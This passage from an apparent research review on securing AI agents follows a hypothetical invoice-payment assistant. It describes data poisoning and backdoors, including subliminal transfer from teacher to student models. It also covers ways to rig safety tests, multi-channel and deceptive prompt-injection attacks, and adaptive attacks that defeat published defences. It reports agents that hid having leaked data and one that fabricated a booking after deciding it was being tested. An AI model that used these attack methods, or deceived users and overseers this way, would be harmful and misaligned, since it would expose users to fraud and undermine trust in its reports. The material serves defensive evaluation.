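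Clean data does not always have this effect, and it made little difference in the 250-document study. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a different poison in *Phantom Transfer* and found that the poisoned share of the data mattered, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Nobody has a rule that predicts which pattern a new poison will follow, so the invoice company would have to test its 50 suspicious invoices together with the other 9,950, in the mixture it intends to use.

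### How a compromised generator affects its student

Synthetic data adds another source of training data that could be compromised. If the invoice company has too few past invoices, it might have a second model write thousands more, with the correct handling of each. Researchers call the model that writes the examples the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". A compromised teacher could write visibly wrong examples, such as payments with no approval, but checking the examples against the payment rules would catch those. The teacher might also pass on a behaviour through examples unrelated to that behaviour.

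Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known case. A teacher model was given a system prompt telling it to love owls, and it then continued sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well, even though the filtered data contained only numbers and separators. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also appeared in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

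The preference for owls passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pick it up. One hypothesis is that, within a given model, a preference for owls is linked to a slight bias in which numbers it picks. A student that starts with the same parameters would have the same link, so learning the bias would also give it the preference. In a different model, the same bias would not be linked to owls.

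Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could pass from one model to another through sequences of numbers. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name, then had them write the sequences. Students from the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned from the teachers' probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names, and the students did so on 23.5%. The students never answered in French on prompts with men's names. When students learned from the text alone, the researchers needed 50 times as many sequences, and the rate for women's names peaked at 17.0%.

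In another experiment, students trained on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Transfer across model families failed again in a letter-counting test, where a student based on another developer's model gained nothing from the teacher's data.

Nief and colleagues doubt that attackers could rely on this route. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Clarke and colleagues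 did get transfer when they trained all the parameters, but in most runs it disappeared as training continued. The effect therefore seems fragile, though LoRA may not be strictly necessary for it.

Poisoned synthetic data can still affect an assistant when the generator comes from a different model family. Draganov and colleagues used a modified form of subliminal learning, and data written by Google's Gemma-3 changed the preferences of GPT-4.1. Using a different family blocks the original form of subliminal learning, but a company still needs to check the generator.

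### Why random prompts rarely find a trigger

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and testers try 10,000 random prompts. The probability that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the backdoor worked on only 8% of the prompts that contained the trigger, they would need about 37 million for the same chance of seeing it work at least once. But an assistant that handles a million prompts a day would receive the trigger about once a day, and an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

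Guessing something close to the trigger may not reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given strings that looked similar to the trigger. But in Clarke and colleagues' experiment on gamed grading, a new system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly twice the untrained model's rate.

Some backdoors are easier to find because they activate by mistake. Zhang and Pei's more selective backdoors did so on about 0.1% of general questions, so 10,000 random prompts would trigger one about ten times. The user would see nothing odd in the answers, and testers would notice only if they recorded every outgoing request. However, the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never activated on one of the study's two sets of ordinary prompts.

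### Planting a known poison

Because searching for an unknown trigger is so unpromising, testers can plant a poison of their own and see whether the company's defences limit the harm. For the invoice assistant, one team would alter the 50 invoices and keep the reference code secret from the staff who prepare the data, train the model and audit it. The chance of harm when somebody uses the code is then

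P(harm) = P(poison passes the data checks) × P(model learns and keeps the backdoor) × P(audit misses it) × P(permissions allow the payment),

where each probability assumes that the earlier defences have failed.

Data checks screen examples before training. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 of them on their own poisoned data, and none consistently removed the poison, not even a judge model given a full description of the attack. In most of these tests, the poisoned examples made up the entire dataset, so the results don't show how well the checks would find 50 altered invoices among 10,000. The invoices might be easier to catch, since each openly breaks the payment rules. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

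Once the model is trained, the company can train a second model on the same data without the 50 invoices and compare the two. The staff who audit the models should not know which is which. Automated audits sometimes detected Draganov and colleagues' attack, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. If an audit finds a bad behaviour, the company can try to trace it to its source. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a result, can find the examples that increase misalignment. This method requires a known behaviour to trace, so it doesn't help when a backdoor is hidden so well that the auditors never see the behaviour.

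Further training on clean data may counter a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor lost little of its effect over three stages of clean training.

Permissions are the easiest defence to test because testers don't need a poisoned model. They can replace the model with a short script that requests a €12,000 payment without a manager's approval. If a separate program blocks the script, it will also block a backdoored assistant that makes the same request. Zhang and Pei recommend but did not test limits of this kind for agents that read private memory. The agent could contact only approved servers, a program would inspect what it sends, and no single run could both read memory and send data to an arbitrary address.

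As with any finite set of attacks, catching all 50 altered invoices would not rule out that subtler poisoning could succeed. The test is most informative when the poisoning succeeds, because it then points to the defence that failed.

### Compromised evaluation data

All of these tests are reliable only if the company can trust its test data. Suppose its safety test for the assistant has 200 hostile invoices and a pass mark of 95%. The assistant handles only 80% of hostile invoices correctly, but there are two simple ways to make the assistant pass.

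The first is to leak the answers. If a share s of the test cases was in the training data and the assistant memorised the right responses, while its true success rate on new cases is r, its score is

score = s + (1 − s) × r.

If 160 of the 200 cases leaked, s is 0.8 and the score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. The assistant passes even though it still mishandles one in five new hostile invoices.

Altering the labels can give the same score. The assistant wrongly pays 40 of the 200 invoices, so if an attacker changes the expected response on 32 of those from "refuse" to "pay", the score is again 96%. Changing labels at random would lower the score of an assistant that is usually right, so the attacker has to know which cases it fails, as someone who had planted a backdoor would.

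Test data can also contain poisoned examples. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied an attack on developers who choose training data because it raises their score on a public benchmark. The attacker supplies data that raises the score and also plants a backdoor. The researchers tested 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. The score rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger.

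In one scenario, the attacker controlled only the benchmark's test questions. The developer had a model write new training examples based on them, then removed any that were too similar to the originals, a standard precaution against test questions leaking into training data. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. The planted behaviours were mild, such as a wrong label or a needless refusal, and the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. But the poisoned data also raised the benchmark score, so a developer who saw only the score would have had a reason to keep the data.

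The invoice company can protect its test by writing some of the hostile invoices after training has finished and keeping them private. It can also have a second person label a random sample. If 32 of the 200 labels are wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one of the errors about 97% of the time. The company can also run the test on an assistant it has deliberately made unsafe, and if that assistant passes, the test is faulty.

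### How far the results carry over to frontier models

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. If a frontier model were trained on a hypothetical 20 trillion tokens, it would have 77 times as much training data, and the 250 documents would make up about 0.000002% of it. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant over a twentyfold range of clean data, so it is plausible that it would stay constant somewhat beyond that range, but nobody has shown that this holds over another factor of 77.

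Hu and colleagues' attack became more effective with each larger model, and Draganov and colleagues saw the same trend in the Gemma 3 family. But frontier developers filter their data more heavily and post-train for much longer than these researchers did, which could remove a backdoor that survived a short course of clean training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on backdoor persistence as inconclusive. A frontier developer should therefore treat a few hundred hostile documents as a credible threat to pretraining, but should not assume they would be enough to plant a harmful action in the finished product.

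The evidence on fine-tuning is closer to practice. Betley and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues all changed the behaviour of commercial OpenAI models, though those models are now old. Many companies fine-tune open models of about the size tested here, often with LoRA. So the 50 altered invoices are a more immediate concern for the invoice company than the pretraining data, and the company can check them much more easily.

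## Simulated workplaces with several compromised channels, including the user

Most of the experiments so far compromised one channel at a time and assumed an honest user. But a dishonest supplier could send the invoice company an email, an invoice and a calendar invitation in the same week. A dishonest employee could also plant a document and then type the request that makes the assistant read it. Testing such cases requires a whole simulated workplace in which the assistant can read messages, change records and move money without hurting anyone.

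### Why testers build replicas

A replica of a payment system gives the assistant the same tools as the real one but moves no real money. If an attack succeeds, the testers can undo the payment, whereas a bank might refuse to reverse a real one. They can also reset the emails and the balance, so that every agent they compare starts from the same state.

A replica also lets testers check the system's final state to see whether an attack worked. This is better evidence than the agent's reply because, as *GreyZone* (2026) points out, a reply that seems to comply with an attack does not show that the agent took the action.

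DTap, the set of more than 50 simulated services mentioned earlier, is the largest replica described here. Chen and colleagues released it in May 2026. It includes copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal and spans 14 domains, such as finance, law and medicine. The simulated tools have the same names, descriptions and inputs as the real ones. In one test, the user asks the agent to read recent emails and answer a customer's request. The emails include a forged thread in which the user seems to have agreed to a payout of $2,500. Afterwards, one program checks whether the customer received the right information, and another searches the simulated PayPal for a completed payout of exactly that amount to the attacker's address.

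All three conditions must hold, so a payout of $2,400 to the attacker would count as a failed attack. A check on the final state reliably detects the harm its author specified, but it can miss a similar harm the author did not expect. It also takes a lot of labor and money to prepare. DTap required about 16,000 hours of work from 17 specialists over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in model usage.

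### Results for eight agents

DTap has 1,998 indirect attacks, in which the user is honest, and 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. It also has 2,806 ordinary tasks that measure how useful the agent is when nobody attacks. Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of a model and an agent framework.

| Framework | Model | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
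|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
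| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

The paper's text describes Claude Code as the most robust agent under both direct and indirect attacks, and gives its 25.2% as the best indirect result. But in the paper's results table, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has a lower indirect rate, 17.7%. Claude Code is the most robust only against direct attacks, where it leads by two percentage points.

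GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has the third-lowest indirect attack success rate, but mostly because it often fails to complete tasks, including harmful ones. In the office-work domain, it completed the user's own task in only 43 of 107 indirect cases, and the attack succeeded in 7.2%. When a hostile user gave it the harmful task directly, the attack success rate in that domain was 61.7%.

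The capable agents completed similar shares of the ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded against them at rates from 17.7% to 55.7%, so a company choosing between them on usefulness alone would learn little about their security. The framework also seems to affect security. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw, where it completed two percentage points fewer of the ordinary tasks. The difference was larger for financial fraud in the office-work domain, where indirect attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in Claude Code but succeeded 60% of the time in OpenClaw, though these rates probably rest on only ten attacks.

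### Attacks through several channels

Chen and colleagues also broke down the results by where the attacker's text appeared. The table gives the success rates for three of the agents. "Environment" means content in the simulated services, such as an email or a calendar note.

| Channel | GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 49.3% | 31.7% | 48.2% |
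| Tool | 41.7% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skill | 83.3% | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Environment | 22.2% | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Skill and tool | 43.6% | 43.6% | 64.1% |
| Environment and tool | 53.5% | 32.1% | 65.0% |

For all three agents, attacks through tools or skills worked more often than attacks through the environment. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat an email as coming from outside but a skill or tool description as part of themselves. The exact rates for skills deserve little weight because all three are consistent with a sample of 18 attacks.

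A combined attack can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless. In one of DTap's examples, an email adds an item to the user's to-do list to change the emergency contact, a Slack message adds another to send the emergency contact a deposit, and a calendar note contains an instruction for the agent to work through the list. The agent first replaces the contact with the attacker and then sends the attacker the deposit. None of the three texts mentions paying a stranger, so a filter that reads them one at a time has little to detect. A separate check on payees, like the supplier register described earlier, would still stop the transfer.

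Some combinations matter because one channel gives the attacker access to another. In an example from *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a user asks an agent to compare two vendors' proposals. The attacker uses the web page for one of them to persuade the agent to install a skill, which stays among the agent's instructions and can steal login details in later sessions.

The figures only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that combining channels often makes attacks more effective. Attacks on GPT-5.4 through a tool and the environment succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% through a tool alone, but attacks through a skill and a tool succeeded much less often than attacks through a skill alone. The rows contain different attacks with different goals, so neither difference isolates the effect of an extra channel. To measure that effect, testers would have to repeat the same attack with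 each part removed, as in the earlier scenario of the false note and the matching invoice.

Success rates also varied by target service. In the office-work domain, indirect attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time on average in Google Calendar and 34.1% in PayPal. Direct attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time in WhatsApp and 11.1% in PayPal. Agents may be more careful when a tool obviously moves money. If so, an attacker has reason to start the fraud in a less conspicuous tool, as in the to-do list example.

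### How the choice of attacks affects the rates

Chen and colleagues had an automated attacker write the attacks, with up to ten rounds to succeed against a surrogate for the agents under test. The surrogate ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, and the benchmark includes only attacks that worked on it. In the customer-relations domain, the attacker achieved about 37% of the goals in the first round and almost all of them by the tenth. The researchers then ran the finished attacks unchanged on the other agents.

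This selection removes attacks that failed on the surrogate, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for an unselected set. But nobody tailored the attacks to the eight agents in the table, and an attacker who did so could probably succeed more often. The selection may also distort the ranking. Attacks fitted to OpenAI's framework have an advantage against other agents in that framework, which could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.2 there and in OpenClaw. Some of the authors, including the project's leader, work for Virtue AI, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection.

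In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) gave the attacker fewer channels and measured higher rates. Their attacker can write only the content that outside services return, such as a customer note or a calendar entry, while the user, the instructions and the tool descriptions are genuine. In the 215 scenarios, which cover 24 business services, the attacker exploits requests that leave a detail unspecified. For example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to an account's owner, and a planted note in the customer's record gives a false address for such summaries.

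Within five attempts, the attack succeeded at least partly in 32% of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. DTap's environment attacks used the same kind of channel but succeeded about 20% to 27% of the time against the three agents in the table above. Much of this difference may be because Dingeto and Leeney counted partial successes and had their attacker write new text for each run, which it could revise after a failure.

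They also chose the 215 scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those that worked at least partly on Claude Haiku 4.5. They therefore describe the rates as upper bounds on what a random sample of scenarios would give, and put more trust in the ranking of the models. On 50 scenarios in which content from one service led to harm in another, the rate for Haiku was 68.0%, compared with 79.5% on the main set. Crossing between services did not make the attack more successful in these scenarios, though it gives the attacker more places to cause harm.

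Two kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model. In these scenarios, the user had set explicit limits, for instance by asking the agent to update only a description. An employee who asks the invoice assistant to pay the October invoice "to the account in the supplier register" may therefore be safer than one who just asks it to pay, although writing a limit in the request doesn't enforce it. Both authors work for StackOne, and the same paper presents the company's filter for tool outputs. The filter cut the attack success rate on three models from 86–88% to 10–11%, but the attacks were written before it was in place.

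### When the user is the attacker

A hostile user can give an agent harmful instructions directly instead of hiding them in a document. When Chen and colleagues stated DTap's harmful goals plainly, almost all the agents refused, and no attack succeeded in the office-work domain. After the automated attacker disguised similar goals, direct attacks succeeded 26.9% to 59.6% of the time. All these agents would therefore have passed a test that used only plainly worded requests.

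Plain words work better when only a company's own rules forbid the request. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) studied customers who want a refund or cancellation that the policy does not allow. They started from ordinary customer service tasks. For the airline tasks, they ran an agent without the airline's policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket, for example, became a forbidden action. They found 20 suitable cases among 50 tasks. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so an agent that got confused and did nothing counted as having resisted.

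The attacker, CRAFT, has four modules run by language models. The first finds the rules that block the customer's request, the second invents a story to get around them, and the third lists true facts the customer should leave out. The fourth conducts the conversation for up to 30 turns. For example, a customer with a cheap ticket might claim that the airline cancelled the flight and never mention the ticket type.

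GPT-4o, then a leading model, played both the agent and the attacker in the main comparison.

| Method in the airline cases | Success per attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Simply asking | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| A well-known general jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The general jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking. A tester who used only that jailbreak would have seriously underestimated the risk, even though it is the most openly hostile of the four methods. Deception added 27.5 percentage points to the rate for simply asking, which was already high. When Nakash and colleagues removed the module that invents the false story, the rate fell to 46.6%, so most of that gain seems to depend on the story.

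CRAFT succeeded much less often in the retail cases, in 2.5% of attempts on GPT-4o and 31.7% on Qwen2.5-70B. For these cases, the researchers added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so. This may be one reason the results differed from the airline cases, since the retail agent had a definite step to carry out instead of a customer's story to judge. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

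Repeating the relevant rules before each of the agent's steps was the most effective of three defences in the airline cases. CRAFT still succeeded against it within four attempts more than 80% of the time, averaged across five models. These models are now old, the number of cases is small, and the attacker had read the whole policy. Such knowledge is realistic at the invoice company, where employees know the €5,000 limit. If an employee tells the assistant that the manager has approved a payment by phone, the assistant should have to find the approval in a record the employee cannot edit.

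### Harm without an attacker

Some of the harm in a simulated workplace would occur even if everyone were honest. In an example from *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathers the customer's address, purchases, refunds and support tickets from several services and posts them in the team's Slack channel. An outside debt collection company also has access to that channel. Each of the 12 planned steps is an ordinary use of a tool, but together they leak the customer's data.

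To find such cases, Jung and colleagues had a model list what each of 914 tools needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm could follow. They linked two tools whenever the first could supply something the second needs. A program started from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and followed the links backwards at random. Another step turned the resulting path into an everyday request and a starting state in which harm was possible. This search reached 37% to 48% of the tools, depending on the agent, far more than were reached by two earlier methods that relied on a model to suggest the whole sequence.

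The search produced harm in 7.6% of 250 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the scenarios were designed to lead to harm and some contained planted attacks. Most of the harm also took more than one request, and the judges found evidence of it in the opening turn in only 1.1% of scenarios. In the others, a model playing the user kept sending requests adapted to the agent's replies until harm occurred or the turns ran out.

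In 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested agents on 12 routine tasks, including staff onboarding, refunds and meeting invitations, to provide a baseline closer to everyday use. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the results for three unnamed models. Each institute designed six of the tasks, built its own testing software and ran all 12 tasks ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent mishandled data at least once, for example by sending internal notes to an outside company. It excludes runs in which the agent never got far enough to be tested.

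| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Singapore's software | 48.3% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Korea's software | 43.3% | 1.7% | 52.5% |
| Korea's tasks, Singapore's software | 53.6% | 40.0% | 63.5% |
| Korea's tasks, Korea's software | 60.0% | 47.1% | 62.0% |

The two sets of software gave broadly similar results on the same tasks, but the choice of tasks made a large difference. Someone who saw only Singapore's six tasks might have concluded that Model B hardly ever leaks data. Models could also do a task correctly but unsafely. In Singapore's runs of a task where a pushy customer asked about a late laptop, Models A and C met every criterion for correct work, but none of their runs was fully safe. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3% across the four rows.

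An attack test that measures leaks needs a baseline without an attacker, because an assistant can also leak data by accident. A poisoning test likewise needs a baseline with honest documents. The baseline matters less when a test measures payments to an attacker's account, since an assistant would hardly ever make one by accident.

### Final states, model judges and simulated users

An agent can deny something it did or report something that never happened. In one of Baek and colleagues' refund runs, the agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it had not. In a flight booking, an agent described a payment confirmation that never appeared on the page and added the supposed flights to a real calendar. DTap's programs would catch a missing payment, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a long message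 reveals too much, so many testers ask another model to judge such cases.

How well model judging works seems to depend on the question. Jung and colleagues asked two models whether a material harm had occurred, whether its cause was plausible and whether the user's requests were benign. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent under test, Claude Opus 5 answered yes to all three in 46.0% of scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.6%. Both did in 19.6%, and at least one did in 50.0%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the Claude judge found less harm than the GPT judge, 16.4% against 19.6%. Each judge therefore found less harm than the other when the agent came from its own model family. This could indicate favouritism, but the comparison does not establish which judge was right. The headline rates count only scenarios where both judges agreed there was harm, so they are the lowest of the available figures.

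Baek and colleagues gave their judge narrower questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained sensitive information. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. In one disagreement, an agent had read only the titles of some reports that contained secrets. The judge rated this safe, but the human reviewer said the run hadn't tested whether the agent could keep the secrets.

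A judge can also consider the record of the agent's actions together with the final state of the environment, as in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026). For the invoice assistant, a program can check the bank for a wrong payment, and a model can answer narrow questions about what the assistant told the supplier.

Simulated users can also cause errors. In Baek and colleagues' flight task, the model playing the user sometimes confirmed a booking that did not exist, and the agent then acted on the false details. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began behaving like an assistant and offered to help the agent. More detailed instructions for the simulated user reduced how often it made up details.

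Agents may also notice that the workplace is fake. This was rare in Baek and colleagues' runs and occurred only in the flight task, but it changed what the agents did. When a booking site failed to open, one agent decided that it was in a test environment and made up a reservation instead of trying again. An agent that reaches the same conclusion during an attack might make or refuse a payment when it would do the opposite if the money were real.

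## Comparisons of fixed attacks with attacks that adapt

Chen and colleagues wrote DTap's attacks in advance and ran them unchanged on the agents they compared. A thief whose forged invoice fails can change it and send another. An adaptive attack likewise changes after a failed attempt during a test. It usually succeeds more often than a fixed attack, partly because it gets more attempts.

### The search loop

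For the invoice assistant, an adaptive test could go as follows:

1. The attacker, who may be a person or a program, proposes a forged invoice.
2. The testers reset the copy of the assistant and the dummy bank, then run the ordinary payment task with that invoice.
3. A program checks the bank for a transfer to the attacker's account.
4. If there is none, the attacker studies whatever feedback the scenario allows and revises the invoice.
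5. The test stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

How an adaptive attack handles spoiled runs affects the result. When a network fault spoils a run, *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker for agents, counts the run against the budget but leaves it out of the failures that guide the next proposal. Otherwise, the attacker might abandon a good attack because of a lost connection.

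An attacker also learns little from being told only whether an attack succeeded. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, instead score each attempt by how far the agent got along a known sequence of harmful tool calls. An invoice that leads the assistant to look up the wrong account therefore scores higher than one it ignores. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. The two methods differ in other ways, so the partial scores may not explain the whole gain.

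When a model scores the attacks, an attacker that optimizes for a high score may learn to fool that model instead of the assistant being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### People, models and numerical optimisation

| Who or what searches | How it finds the next attempt | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
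| People | They read the system's replies and try new ideas | Ordinary use of the system; knowing its defences helps |
| Another model | It reads failed attempts and rewrites them, or training rewards it for attacks that score well | Replies and a score, usually over many runs |
| Numerical optimisation | A program calculates which changes of token make the harmful output more likely | The model's parameters for the most direct methods; token probabilities for some others |

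Numerical optimisation works very well against image classifiers, where a program can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text can't be adjusted so finely, and swapping one word for another can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues call current methods of this kind unreliable for language models. These methods also need many queries. One well-known method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens.

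A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't read the parameters, so it has to rely on people and other models. If it runs an open model on its own computers instead, it can use the parameters as well.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For each defence, they chose the search method they thought most likely to work, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

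The original papers on most of the 12 defenses reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran those fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and measured rates as low as 1%. The table gives the rates under adaptive attack.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text, such as documents, so that the model does not obey it | Above 95% |
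| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% each |
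| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The researchers followed each defence's original test, and those tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the defences. For example, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users who ask for harmful content, whereas MELON is meant to protect an honest user from malicious instructions in a document.

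MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden second request, shows how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. The search beat it 76% of the time without information about its design and 95% of the time with it. A company that relies on keeping its defence secret should therefore test it against attackers who know the design.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a subset of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% doesn't mean that a typical participant would beat the search.

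All 12 defences depend on a model behaving well or on a detector recognising an attack. The results are weak evidence about fixed rules outside the model, such as the supplier register that blocks payments to unknown accounts. Several published designs of that kind reportedly allowed almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they were tested mainly against fixed attacks. An adaptive test of the register would have to look for harm the rule permits, such as overpaying a registered supplier.

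### Earlier tests by the US government and Google

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, compared existing and new attacks on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. It was testing for agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then developed new attacks with its British counterpart, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

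Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on defending its Gemini models describes automated attackers that can adapt to a defence. In its main scenario, a hostile email tries to make the assistant send the user's private details to the attacker. Some defences that worked well against attacks written for an unprotected Gemini did much worse when the attacker could revise the email to get past that defence. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, which made it harder to hijack but not immune.

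### More attempts or better ones

An adaptive attacker gets many attempts, so comparing it with a single fixed attempt mixes the effect of revising the attack with the effect of repetition. In the US institute's tests, trying each attack 25 times without revising it raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack three leading models in 21 scenarios. Counting only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. Over 15 rounds, in which the attacker saw each reply before writing again, it was 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defending model. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker could not gradually weaken its defenses over one long conversation.

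Suppose a fixed attack succeeds 1% of the time, and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 15 is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the rise if the true first-round rate was near 1%, but far less if that rate was near zero or if the same message tends to fail every time. To separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation, testers need a third condition in which fixed attacks also get 15 attempts. For the invoice assistant, they would compare one standard forgery, 15 standard forgeries, and 15 attempts in which the attacker revises the forgery after each failure.

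Results also depend on which model generates the attacks. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of the three attacking models, they had up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model produced. More attempts from the same attacker may add less, since many can be near copies of each other (discussed in a later section).

Adaptive tests also revealed weaknesses that don't show up in averages. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Each figure for that scenario comes from about 15 runs, so the 95% intervals are wide (36–80% and 1–30%), though they don't overlap. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), likewise found that models ranked differently when attackers had several turns instead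 of one. A company choosing a model for its invoice assistant should therefore compare the candidates on invoice fraud and with a realistic number of turns.

### The target as a critic of attacks

To revise a failed attack, the attacker has to work out why it failed and then write a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested in October who should do each part. They compared three arrangements in four of DTap's domains, using the same underlying model in every role.

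| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The session that was attacked | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The session that was attacked | The session that was attacked | 46.2% |

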